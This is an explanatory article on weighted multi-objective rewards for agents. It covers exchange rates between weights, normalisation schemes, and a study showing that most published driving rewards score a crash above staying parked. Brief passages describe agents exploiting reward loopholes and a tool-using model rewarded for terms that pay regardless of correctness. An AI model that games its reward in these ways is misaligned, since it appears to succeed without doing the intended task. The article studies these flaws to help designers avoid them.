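# Weighted multi-term objectives for agents: normalisation, sensitivity analysis and terms that have no effect

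## What is a weighted objective, and what does it make an agent do?

A weighted objective is a formula that combines several measurements of an agent's behaviour into a single number. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, and the agent's task is to make the total as large as possible. Such formulas are common because most methods for training or steering an agent can maximise only one number, but the people who build the agent usually want several things from it. For example, they may want it to succeed while using few resources and without hindering anyone else.

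*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants electricity, enough water for irrigation and no floods. Engineers typically assign a number to each kind of event (a reward for power, a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, a large penalty for a flood), run the learning agent, watch what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process". It can end with an acceptable policy that is far from the best one.

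### Reward, return and the weighted sum

An agent is any system that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a robot controller, a route planner, or a language model that can call a search engine. Its policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, often by giving each possible action a probability. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action. The return is the sum of these rewards over a run. Many set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

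Both the policy and the world can be random, so one policy can produce many different returns. The usual target is therefore the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, with each run counted in proportion to its probability. A policy whose return is 10 half the time and 0 the other half has an expected return of 5, the same as a policy whose return is always 5. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

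When an agent has several objectives, each step yields a reward vector, a list with one number per objective. In the Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid*, a simulated humanoid for testing learning methods, the two numbers are for forward speed and the control cost of the movement. If one policy runs faster and another uses less effort, the vectors alone don't determine which policy is better, and someone has to decide how much speed is worth how much effort.

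Scalarisation makes that decision by turning the vector into one number. Linear scalarisation, by far the simplest kind, is the weighted sum:

U = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ

Each x is a term, one component of the objective before weighting, and each w is that term's weight, the amount that one unit of the term contributes to the total. For something undesirable, such as cost, the designer can either subtract the cost or define the term as minus the cost and add it; the arithmetic is the same. In MO-Humanoid, weights of 1.25 on speed and 0.1 on control cost give the same reward as the standard single-objective version, so that reward was already a weighted sum.

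A weighted sum is appealing partly because it needs no new methods. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that maximising a fixed weighted sum of several rewards is ordinary reinforcement learning with that sum as the single reward. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, accepts that splitting the reward into parts therefore adds nothing in theory, but argues that it makes the reward easier to specify. Williams trained separate models to score answers on principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and combined their scores to train language models. The separate scores show how an answer did on each principle, which a single overall score would hide.

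Because a weighted sum is linear, scoring each run and then averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the runs' objective values and then scoring the average. Suppose a policy's two equally likely runs score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two objectives. With weights of one half each, both runs score 0.5, and so does the averaged vector (0.5, 0.5). If the utility were instead the lower of the two numbers, each run would score 0 but the averaged vector would score 0.5. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) makes the general point that the two procedures agree when the utility is linear.

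A weighted sum can prevent an agent from ever choosing a balanced option, however the designer tunes the weights. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two terms, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The balanced option always totals 0.45, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more, so the balanced option is never selected even though neither of the others beats it on both terms. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly warns that a linear sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour.

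Each term in a weighted sum also adds to the total separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts how a tool-using language model was trained on a reward for correctness plus a bonus for grounding, minus penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. This reward produced better behaviour than correctness alone. But each term contributed whether or not the answer was correct, and the account concludes that such a reward "describes a good agent without requiring one".

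The weights can limit this problem if the designer knows the range of each term. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on an answer score plus 0.25 times a retrieval bonus, where both the score and the bonus range from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer therefore earns at least 1, and a fully wrong one at most 0.25. The bonus can still change the ranking of partly correct answers. For example, an answer that scores 0.3 with the full bonus totals 0.55, which beats an answer that scores 0.5 with no bonus.

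### Three plans

A small example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. An agent has a job to do and can choose between three plans. It scores them by

U = 10S − 1C − 0.1H

where S is the success rate, C is the cost in dollars and H is the number of minutes that the plan takes from another agent, which has work of its own. (The plans are called A, B and C; "plan C" always means the plan, and a bare C the cost.)

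| Plan | Success rate S | Cost C ($) | Minutes H | 10S | −1C | −0.1H | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 8.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | **6.8** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 5.8 |

The agent picks plan B, even though B is not the best on any single measurement. Plan A succeeds more often, and plan C is cheaper and takes none of the other agent's time. B scores higher than A because, under these weights, its savings add more to the score than its slightly lower success rate takes away.

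### Picking the best score and training on the score

The agent in the example computes U for every plan and chooses the plan with the highest value. It applies the weights each time it chooses, so changing them can change its next choice. It will choose a worse plan than the formula recommends only if S, C or H is measured wrongly or a plan is left off the list.

Many agents instead learn a policy from the score during training, then act on that policy without necessarily computing U. Changing the weights for such an agent normally means training it again. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that avoids retraining by taking the weights as an input. Their results also show that a trained agent can be far from the optimum of its own objective.

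In one experiment, an agent pushes a particle along a line towards a goal. Its objective has two weighted terms, −1 for every time step until the particle arrives and minus the fuel burned. As the weight on time increased, the agent generally arrived sooner and burned more fuel, as expected. With all the weight on fuel, the best policy is not to move, but the trained agent kept up a small, constant acceleration and burned fuel without ever reaching the goal. At small but positive weights on time, the optimal policy is to accelerate fully, coast and then brake fully. The agent instead learned to lower its maximum acceleration.

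Many current language models are trained with a policy gradient method. The training program samples actions or answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make those scoring above a baseline more probable and those scoring below it less probable. The advantage is the score minus the baseline, and it sets the direction and size of the change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the advantage as the expected return after a given action minus the expected return of following the policy from that situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a simple estimate for language models that uses the average score of the other sampled answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

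Suppose a policy in training proposes each of the three plans once, and each plan's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other two. Plan A's advantage is 6.0 − 6.3 = −0.3, plan B's is 6.8 − 5.9 = +0.9, and plan C's is 5.8 − 6.4 = −0.6. The update makes B more likely and A and C less likely.

Suppose the policy rarely tries B, and a batch contains only A and plan C. A's advantage is now +0.2, although A and the weights haven't changed, so training pushes the policy towards A. An agent that compares all three plans never picks A under this formula, but a policy in training may move towards it for a while, because the advantage measures a plan against whatever else the policy tried. A formula is therefore better evidence of what an agent does when the agent maximises it directly than when the agent was trained on it.

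### Why only the ratios matter

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number k multiplies every score by k. If B scored higher than A before, it still does, because k × 6.8 is greater than k × 6.0, so the best choice stays the same.

Designers often use this freedom to make the weights sum to one, as Hayes and colleagues do in their definition of a linear utility. In the example, with cost and minutes counted as negative terms, the weights are 10, 1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.1, gives about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. The plans now score about 0.54, 0.61 and 0.52, and the agent still picks B.

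The same holds for agents that act over many steps in an uncertain world. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states that scaling a reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), which fits weights by asking people to compare hypothetical outcomes, treats the weights as a vector in which only the direction matters. Choosing three weights therefore involves only two independent decisions, and a statement such as "success has a weight of 10" can't be interpreted without the other weights and the units.

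*SUN* (2026), a robot-learning system, uses a language model to choose the initial reward weights. The model's prompt includes an instruction to tune only the ratios between the weights, because the program divides the reward by their sum.

Changing one weight on its own, however, can change the agent's choice. If the success weight drops from 10 to 4 and the other two stay the same, the plans score 0.6, 2.0 and 2.2, so the agent switches to plan C. Outcomes also don't change in proportion to weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power won't necessarily double a plant's average power output.

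The scaling result concerns which policies are optimal, but training may not produce an optimal policy, so rescaling the weights can still affect a trained agent. Dividing all the weights by 11.1 also divides the advantages by 11.1. B's advantage falls from +0.9 to about +0.08, and the same learning procedure takes smaller steps unless something in it compensates.

Some agents are also designed not to take the best option every time. For example, an agent might choose each plan with probability proportional to e raised to the power U. On the original scores, it chooses B about 55% of the time. Dividing the scores by 11.1 lowers that to about 35%, only slightly more than for either of the other two plans. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that positive scaling preserves every preference between gambles over outcomes but can change this kind of randomised policy.

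Language-model training often has a similar feature. Lambert gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a penalty that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. If a designer divides every reward weight by 11.1 and leaves β alone, the best policy is the same as if the designer had kept the old weights and multiplied β by 11.1, so the model stays closer to where it started. The ratios still decide the best policy if β is counted as one of the weights.

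A reader who meets a formula like 10S − 1C − 0.1H in a paper or a system's documentation should ask two questions about it. The first is what exchange rate it sets between success and dollars, and between dollars and another agent's minutes. The second is whether it contains a dead term, one that the designer could delete without changing anything the agent does.

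## What exchange rate does a set of weights imply?

The exchange rate between two terms is the ratio of their weights, so one unit of term i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ units of term j. If an agent gains an amount a of term i and gives up an amount b of term j, the total rises by wᵢ·a and falls by wⱼ·b. These changes cancel when b/a = wᵢ/wⱼ.

In the running example, U = 10S − 1C − 0.1H, one unit of S is a solved task. A solved task is worth 10/1 = 10 dollars, and a minute of the other agent's time is worth 0.1/1 dollars, or 10 cents. A solved task is therefore also worth 100 minutes of the other agent's time, even if the designer never considered that rate.

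These rates explain why the agent chooses plan B. Switching to plan A would raise the success rate by 0.1, which is worth $1. It would also cost $1.20 more in cash and take six more minutes, valued at 10 cents each, for a total of $1.80. The net loss of 80 cents equals the difference between the two plans' scores, 6.8 and 6.0.

Exchange rates are easier to argue about than weights. Few people have an opinion on whether 0.1 is the right weight for another agent's time, but many would have an opinion on whether $6 an hour is too little.

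A weighted sum applies the same exchange rate no matter how much of each term the agent already has. Lund (1994), in *Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods*, derives the weighted sum as an approximation to a more general utility function near present conditions, with each weight equal to the gain in utility per unit of its criterion. If so, 10 cents a minute might be a fair price for a few minutes of the other agent's time but a poor one for a whole day of it.

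### Why a weight does not measure importance

If the designer records cost in cents and time in hours, the weights have to become 10, 0.01 and 6 to keep the same trade-offs. The agent chooses exactly as before, but the weight on the other agent's time has gone from a tenth of the weight on cost to 600 times it. Because the sizes of the weights depend on the units, they can't show which term matters more.

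They also leave out how far each term can vary. Across the three plans, success ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, so it can move the total by 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. Cost can move it by 1.8 and minutes by 1.0. If the success rates were instead 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, success could move the total by only 0.2, and cost would mostly determine how the plans rank, even though success would still have a weight of 10.

Decision analysts handle this with swing weighting, in which each term's weight reflects how much a move from worst to best on that term is worth. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide, describes a simple version. Participants score the options on each criterion, with 0 for the worst option and 100 for the best. They then pick the criterion on which the difference between worst and best matters most to them and give it a weight of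 100. They weight the other criteria relative to that one, so a criterion whose difference matters half as much gets 50.

The guide warns against setting weights from importance alone. In its example, most buyers of a family car would call safety highly important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety does little to separate them and should get a low weight.

Someone could recover the running example's weights by scoring a change in each term and dividing each score by the size of the change. Suppose they give 100 to raising success from 0.6 to 0.9, 60 to cutting the cost from $2.00 to $0.20, and 33.3 to cutting the other agent's time from ten minutes to zero. Dividing gives about 333 per solved task, 33.3 per dollar and 3.33 per minute. These are in the ratio 10 : 1 : 0.1, the same as the weights in the original formula.

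Lund shows how stating importance separately from the ranges can change the decision. Option A scores 1 and 5 on two criteria, and option B scores 2 and 3. If a unit of either criterion is worth the same, A wins. A common method instead divides each score by the options' total on that criterion and then applies importance weights, here one half each. B now wins by 0.52 to 0.48. Because the totals were 3 and 8, dividing by them made a unit of the first criterion worth 8/3 units of the second, a rate nobody chose. In Lund's random trials, 1,000 for each problem size, this method and the direct weighted sum picked different winners in 4.3% to 13.3% of cases.

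### Indifference points

Exchange rates also determine which risks are worth taking. If doing nothing scores 0 and an attempt at the job takes $2 and ten minutes, then the attempt scores 10p − 3 on average, where p is the chance of success. The indifference point is p = 0.3, and above it trying scores higher than not trying. A designer who would not try at a 35% chance of success therefore disagrees with the formula, and can learn this without running any agent.

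Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to self-driving cars. They examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and chose 10 for close study, usually contacting the authors for missing details. The calculation was possible for nine of the 10, and in the tenth a collision appeared to be impossible.

For each reward function, they estimated the return of three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but in seven of the nine reward functions the crash scored higher.

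One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, if damage runs from 0 to 1 as Knox and colleagues describe it, so wrecking the car lowers the score as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scores 501, the parked car 0 and the completed trip 1,003. Different damage units would change the rate, but the damage from a crash would have to exceed 25 million units for the parked car to score higher.

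The other two reward functions rank the trips correctly, so for them Knox and colleagues could solve for the indifference point p, the share of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return G:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

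This ratio is also an exchange rate. The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the denominator is what a success gains. A crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

### Working out 0.11 km per collision

The shorter of the two distances comes from the reward in Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives +1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step. Knox and colleagues assumed that a left turn covers six lane widths, about 0.02 km, and takes four seconds. A car that never moves reaches the 20-second time limit.

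| Trip | Time steps | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

A crash loses 9.1 compared with staying parked and a success gains 1.8, so it takes 9.1/1.8 ≈ 5.06 successful turns to make up for one crash. The break-even success rate p is therefore about 0.835. At that rate, the car would travel (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision. A car that crashed on one turn in six would score about as well as one that stayed parked.

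The calculation gives about five successes per crash, not the ten implied by the weights of −10 and +1, because waiting also loses points. The time limit therefore affects the result too. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections with blocked views. If the parked car has to wait the full 60 seconds, its return drops to −3, and the same weights give about 0.05 km per collision.

The stricter reward function comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. The published working contains a mistake. The appendix gives the crash return as −515.71, which would put the indifference point at only about 0.2 km. Recomputing the return from the reward formula gives about −2,342, which leads to 1.02 km.

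### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. As a deliberately low bar, they estimated a collision rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the sober rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still score as well as a parked car.

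Human crash rates vary widely with the place and with what counts as a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco. Even the San Francisco figure is about 24,000 times the strictest reward function's 1.02 km, so the choice of benchmark hardly affects the conclusion. Knox and colleagues reasonably exempt one of the nine papers because its task was a racing video game.

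One argument for small collision penalties is that an agent crashes constantly early in training. Under a heavy penalty, it may correctly learn that it drives too badly to move at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. Either way, the final weights would reflect an acceptable level of risk.

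They also suggest stating every term in money, which removes the need for weights. Some of these prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Officials use this figure to price small reductions in the risk of death.

### The other checks, and the missing details

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, including ranking the trips and finding the indifference point. Two others test for definite faults. The first fault is rewarding a style of driving rather than its results, which can change which policy is best. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly did this, for example by rewarding the agent for keeping to the centre of the lane. The second is a loophole that a trained agent has learned to exploit.

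The remaining four checks can suggest a fault but not prove one. They cover whether the reward omits an outcome that matters, counts the same outcome twice, was designed by trial and error, or has an incomplete published description. Authors explained how they designed the reward for eight of the publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

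Only one of the 10 closely studied papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. These details can change an exchange rate as much as the weights do. In a highway-driving paper by Min, Kim and Huh (2019), the agent receives up to 1 point for speed at every time step and loses 10 for a collision. The first author didn't know how much simulated time a step represented, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second, a common default in the software. At that rate, the penalty for a collision equals the maximum speed reward for a third of a second of driving. At one step per second, it would equal the maximum reward for ten seconds.

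They also assumed a one-kilometre route when a paper gave too little information to estimate the length, and assumed that the cars otherwise drove near-ideally. They expected that other assumptions would not change the broad results, and this holds in the highway case. Even at one step per second, a crash halfway along the route scores about 15, while keeping the car off the road scores 0.

The result also assumes no discounting. Nearly all the papers shrank later rewards during training, but Knox and colleagues added up the rewards at full value because they considered discounting a training aid and not part of the task. Applying the intersection paper's discount factor of 0.99 at every 0.2-second step changes the result from 0.11 to about 0.14 km per collision.

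### What the trained drivers did

An indifference point depends only on the reward and the rules of the task, so it can expose a bad objective before anyone trains an agent. It doesn't predict how often a trained agent will crash. For the left turn in the worked example, driving and staying parked score the same at a success rate of 83.5%, but the lowest rate that Isele and colleagues report is 99.42%.

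The reward itself explains much of this gap. Waiting one more second before turning lowers the reward by 0.05 points, while replacing a crash with a success raises it by 10.9, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by about half a percentage point. A reward function can give reckless driving a higher score than staying parked and still give careful driving a much higher score than either.

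Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers on a reward that looks even more lenient. Reaching the goal adds 1, each collision subtracts 0.75, and the car carries on after a collision. A trip that reaches the goal with one collision penalty therefore scores 0.25, more than staying parked. In unfamiliar scenarios, the trained drivers still reached their goals 99.81% of the time and collided in only 0.44% of cases.

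The indifference point matters more when careful driving can't remove the risk, as in a snowstorm. If even the best available driver would crash on one turn in ten, the intersection reward averages about −0.3 for driving and −1 for staying parked, so an agent that maximised it would set off even though a sensible person would stay at home.

Crash rates also depend on training and on the surrounding traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that collisions fell from 46.6% to 7.6% as the number of training maps rose from 10 to 50,000. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), drivers trained among copies of themselves had few at-fault collisions when driving among those copies but did much worse among cars that followed a standard traffic model, whether the reward was simple or more complex.

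Even a large change in the exchange rate may not affect behaviour. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy that takes its reward weights as inputs, and gave each simulated car its own penalty weight, between 0 and 1, for hitting the edge of the road. Cars with very low weights hit the edge more often, but the frequency levelled off above about 0.25, even though going from 0.25 to 1 quadruples the penalty for each hit relative to the reward for progress along the route. They suggest this is probably because hitting the edge brings little benefit, so a modest penalty is enough to deter it.

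## Which ways of normalising keep the intended trade-offs?

In the formula 10S − 1C − 0.1H, a solved task is worth $10 only if the program applies those weights to success rates, dollars and minutes. Many programs first rescale the terms, for instance so that each runs from 0 to 1, and then apply the designer's weights. This kind of normalisation can change the trade-offs between terms even when the weights stay the same.

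Suppose a program replaces the term xᵢ with (xᵢ − aᵢ)/sᵢ and keeps the weight wᵢ. Multiplying out gives

wᵢ·(xᵢ − aᵢ)/sᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ)·xᵢ − wᵢ·aᵢ/sᵢ

The second part is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. The first part is the original term with an effective weight of wᵢ/sᵢ. The exchange rate between terms i and j therefore changes from wᵢ/wⱼ to (wᵢ/wⱼ)·(sⱼ/sᵢ). All the exchange rates stay the same only if every term has the same s, or if the designer multiplies each wᵢ by sᵢ to cancel the division.

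*About the Objective Functions*, a documentation page for the engineering software Abaqus, gives the objective as a sum in which each component is multiplied by its weight factor and divided by its scale factor. Doubling a component's scale factor therefore has the same effect as halving its weight.

The shift aᵢ is harmless only if the program applies it once per option. If the program subtracts it from the reward at every time step, a run of T steps loses T times aᵢ, so long runs lose more than short ones. The −0.01 per step in the intersection reward has this effect.

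Dividing all the weights by their sum keeps the exchange rates between terms, because it scales every weight by the same factor. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) applies the same principle to advantages by dividing those of all the reward components by a single number, chosen so that their sum has a variance of one. Standard training software rescales advantages to a variance of one in each batch, and doing that separately for each component would erase the components' relative sizes.

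### Scaling each term from 0 to 1

Min-max scaling subtracts a term's smallest value and divides by its range. Across the three plans, the range is 0.3 for success, $1.80 for cost and ten minutes for the other agent's time. The table shows the scaled terms, the totals with the original weights and the totals with weights that cancel the scaling.

| Plan | S, scaled | C, scaled | H, scaled | Weights 10, 1, 0.1 | Weights 3, 1.8, 1 | Original U |
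|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | **8.9** | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 6.3 | **1.0** | **6.8** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |

With the original weights, the agent now picks plan A. The effective weight on success rises to 10/0.3 ≈ 33.3, and the weight on cost drops to 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56. Their ratio goes from 10:1 to 60:1, so the agent will pay up to $60 for a solved task. It now values a minute of the other agent's time at 1.8 cents, down from 10 cents.

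Multiplying each weight by its term's range gives the compensated weights: 10 × 0.3 = 3, 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. With these weights, plan B is again the best, beating plan A by 0.8 and plan C by 1.0 as it did originally. Every total is lower by the same 5.8, so the differences don't change. The compensated weights are in the same ratio as the earlier swing weights.

Engineers often normalise so that the solution reflects the weights. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) uses min-max scaling for this purpose, because objectives can differ by orders of magnitude. This works if the designer chose the weights for the scaled terms. If the weights were set per unit of each unscaled term, as in the running example, scaling makes the solution less consistent with them.

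### Other choices of scale

Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, describe scaling each objective by the distance between its best and worst values. The best values, which are the best each objective can reach on its own, form the utopia point, which usually no single option achieves. They define the worst value either as the worst the objective can take at all, or as the worst it takes among the options that are best on some single objective. Optimisers often call worst values of the second kind the nadir point. Marler and Arora consider this scaling the most robust of the transformations they list.

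In the example, plan A is best on success and plan C is best on cost and minutes. The differences between these two plans equal the earlier ranges (0.3 for success, 1.8 for cost and 10 for minutes), so best-to-worst scaling also raises the value of a solved task to $60.

A z-score is a term's value minus the term's average, divided by its standard deviation. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, argues that a weighted sum of z-scores is the only valid way to combine preference scores. Preference scores have no natural zero or unit, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Wolfert argues that unless differences on separate criteria share a unit, a criterion can dominate because of its scale, when only its weight should let it do so.

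Z-scores preserve proportions within each criterion, so a gap in cost that is twice as large as another stays twice as large, but they don't preserve exchange rates between criteria. Treating one standard deviation of cost as equal to one of success is a value judgement, and the spread of the available options can't justify it. In the running example, the standard deviations are about 0.125, 0.748 and 4.11. The second is six times the first, so the original weights again imply $60 for a solved task.

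Another method divides each term by its value under some reference option or policy. Mausser, in *Normalization in Multi-Objective Optimization*, applies it to investment portfolios, where the variance of returns may be around 0.01 and trading costs around 10,000. If an investor considers the two equally important, the weight on variance has to be a million times larger than the weight on costs. Mausser gets the weights by dividing each stated priority by the ideal value of its objective. Finding the ideal value can take too long, so Mausser suggests using the value for the investor's current holdings instead. This fails when that value is zero, as it typically is for an investor who holds nothing yet.

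The agent's choice among the three plans depends on which plan's values are used as the reference. The agent chooses plan A when the terms are divided by plan A's values, and plan B when they are divided by plan B's. Plan C can't be the reference because it takes zero minutes, and the time term can't be divided by zero.

| Normalisation | Weights used | Solved task | Minute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
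| None | 10, 1, 0.1 | $10 | 10¢ | B |
| Weights sum to one | 0.901, 0.090, 0.009 | $10 | 10¢ | B |
| Min-max or best-to-worst | 10, 1, 0.1 | $60 | 1.8¢ | A |
| Z-scores | 10, 1, 0.1 | $60 | 1.8¢ | A |
| Divide by plan A's values | 10, 1, 0.1 | $22 | 2¢ | A |
| Divide by plan B's values | 10, 1, 0.1 | $10 | 2¢ | B |
| Min-max, compensated | 3, 1.8, 1 | $10 | 10¢ | B |
| Min-max, equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | $6 | 18¢ | C |

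### Scales that move

Compensated weights work only while the ranges stay the same. Suppose the designer has set them to 3, 1.8 and 1, and the agent then finds a plan D that succeeds 60% of the time, costs $9.20 and takes ten minutes. D is clearly worse than plan C, which succeeds just as often, costs 20 cents and takes no one's time. But if the program recomputes the ranges to include D, the range of cost grows from $1.80 to $9.00 and its effective weight falls from 1 to 0.2, so a solved task is now worth $50. Plan A then scores 1.64 and plan B 1.48, so adding D makes the agent switch from B to A.

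Under Marler and Arora's second definition, plan D doesn't affect the worst values, because it isn't the best plan on any term. But the option of doing nothing, which costs $0, takes no minutes and never succeeds, is the best on cost, so its success rate of 0 becomes the new worst value for success. The value of a solved task then drops to about $3.70, and the agent switches to plan C. Under the original formula, doing nothing scores 0, and adding it as an option has no effect.

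Z-scores have the same weakness. Wolfert's worked example ranks four designs on functionality, footprint and costs, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 and scores from 0 to 100. The third design scores 20, 45 and 55, and the fourth scores 85, 60 and 0. Both have a weighted sum of 40, but z-scores put the third ahead, at −0.394 against −0.439. Adding a fifth design that scores 50, 50 and 0 puts the fourth ahead of the third, at −0.185 against −0.277, even though the fifth is no better than the fourth on any criterion. This may be acceptable on Wolfert's view that preferences are always relative to the alternatives at hand, but not to a designer who wants to trade the criteria at a fixed rate.

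During training, the set of options is whatever the agent has tried so far. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) train a robot to search an area while limiting its exposure, and rescale each return by running estimates of the lowest and highest values seen during training. Their objective isn't a plain weighted sum, but its weights act on the scaled returns, so the effect of one unit of a return still depends on that return's range. A range set by all-time extremes can only widen, so one disastrous early run could reduce a term's influence for the rest of training, even after the agent has stopped behaving that way.

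Other systems scale each term using values from a smaller group. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) learns weights from people's choices between two explanations. One version divides each term by its larger value in the pair, so one unit of a term can count for more in one question than in the next. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the minimum and maximum from runs with similar preference weights. If all the runs in a group are fast, their speeds span a narrow range, and a small gain in speed looks large after scaling.

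If a designer fixes each objective's range in advance, adding a bad candidate doesn't change how the objectives are scaled. *My Chemical Harness* (2026), a system in which language models design molecules, scales each objective between configured lower and upper bounds. It also clips values outside the bounds to 0 or 1, so a molecule far beyond an objective's upper bound scores the same on that objective as one exactly on it. Each objective therefore has a constant effective weight inside its bounds and none outside them.

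Fixed bounds require someone to know the range beforehand. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) instead scores each sample against the rest of its batch, and compares this with min-max scaling over known ranges. Averaged over five training runs each, the two methods reached similar sets of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, and between humour and helpfulness. This is good evidence that either method can find the available compromises, but weaker evidence that the weights keep their meaning, because the same pair of weights can select a different compromise under each method even when the sets match.

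### When a term is missing

Dividing by the sum of the weights is safe when every case has every term. *My Chemical Harness* computes its score this way, as a weighted mean:

F = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If a program applies this formula to incomplete data by leaving out a missing term and dividing by the sum of the remaining weights, it effectively fills the gap with the weighted average of the terms that are present. A plan that does well on those terms then gets a good score on the missing one too, even though nobody measured it.

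In the running example, suppose each term is scaled from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best, and the compensated weights are 3, 1.8 and 1. Plan A scores 3/5.8 ≈ 0.52, plan B 3.8/5.8 ≈ 0.66 and plan C 2.8/5.8 ≈ 0.48. If plan A's cost is missing, the program divides A's 3 by 4, the sum of the remaining weights, instead of 5.8. Plan A, the most expensive, then scores 0.75 and wins.

A term may also be missing for a whole task. Suppose an agent trains on two equally common kinds of task, one where a grader can check success and one where nobody can. On the ungraded tasks, success drops out and the other two weights, 1 and 0.1, are divided by 1.1 instead of 11.1. Within each kind of task, the remaining exchange rates are still correct, so the ranking of plans doesn't change, but the exchange rates between the two kinds are far off. A solved task adds 10/11.1 ≈ 0.90 to the score, while a dollar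 saved on an ungraded task adds 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. If one policy has to serve both, training will give up a solved task to save about $1 on ungraded tasks, instead of the intended $10. Keeping the divisor at 11.1 for every task prevents this.

### When nobody intended an exchange rate

So far the weights have expressed trade-offs that the designer meant to keep. Often there is no such trade-off to keep. A learned reward model's output has no unit, for example, and nobody can say how many points of "helpfulness" are worth a dollar. If the designer adds such a term without rescaling it, its influence depends on an arbitrary scale. RDocumentation's *Multi-objective combinatorial optimization problems*, which describes a package for choosing sampling locations, warns that the objective with the largest values may dominate, so that the weights no longer express what the user wants. It recommends scaling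 the objectives to roughly the same range.

Equal influence is a sensible starting point. Mausser takes it to mean that if two competing objectives are equally important, the solution should bring each about equally close, in percentage terms, to its ideal. But equal influence still sets an exchange rate between objectives. With min-max scaling and equal weights, the three-plan agent values a solved task at $6 and a minute at 18 cents, and it picks plan C. A designer can calculate these prices by dividing the effective weights, then decide whether they are acceptable.
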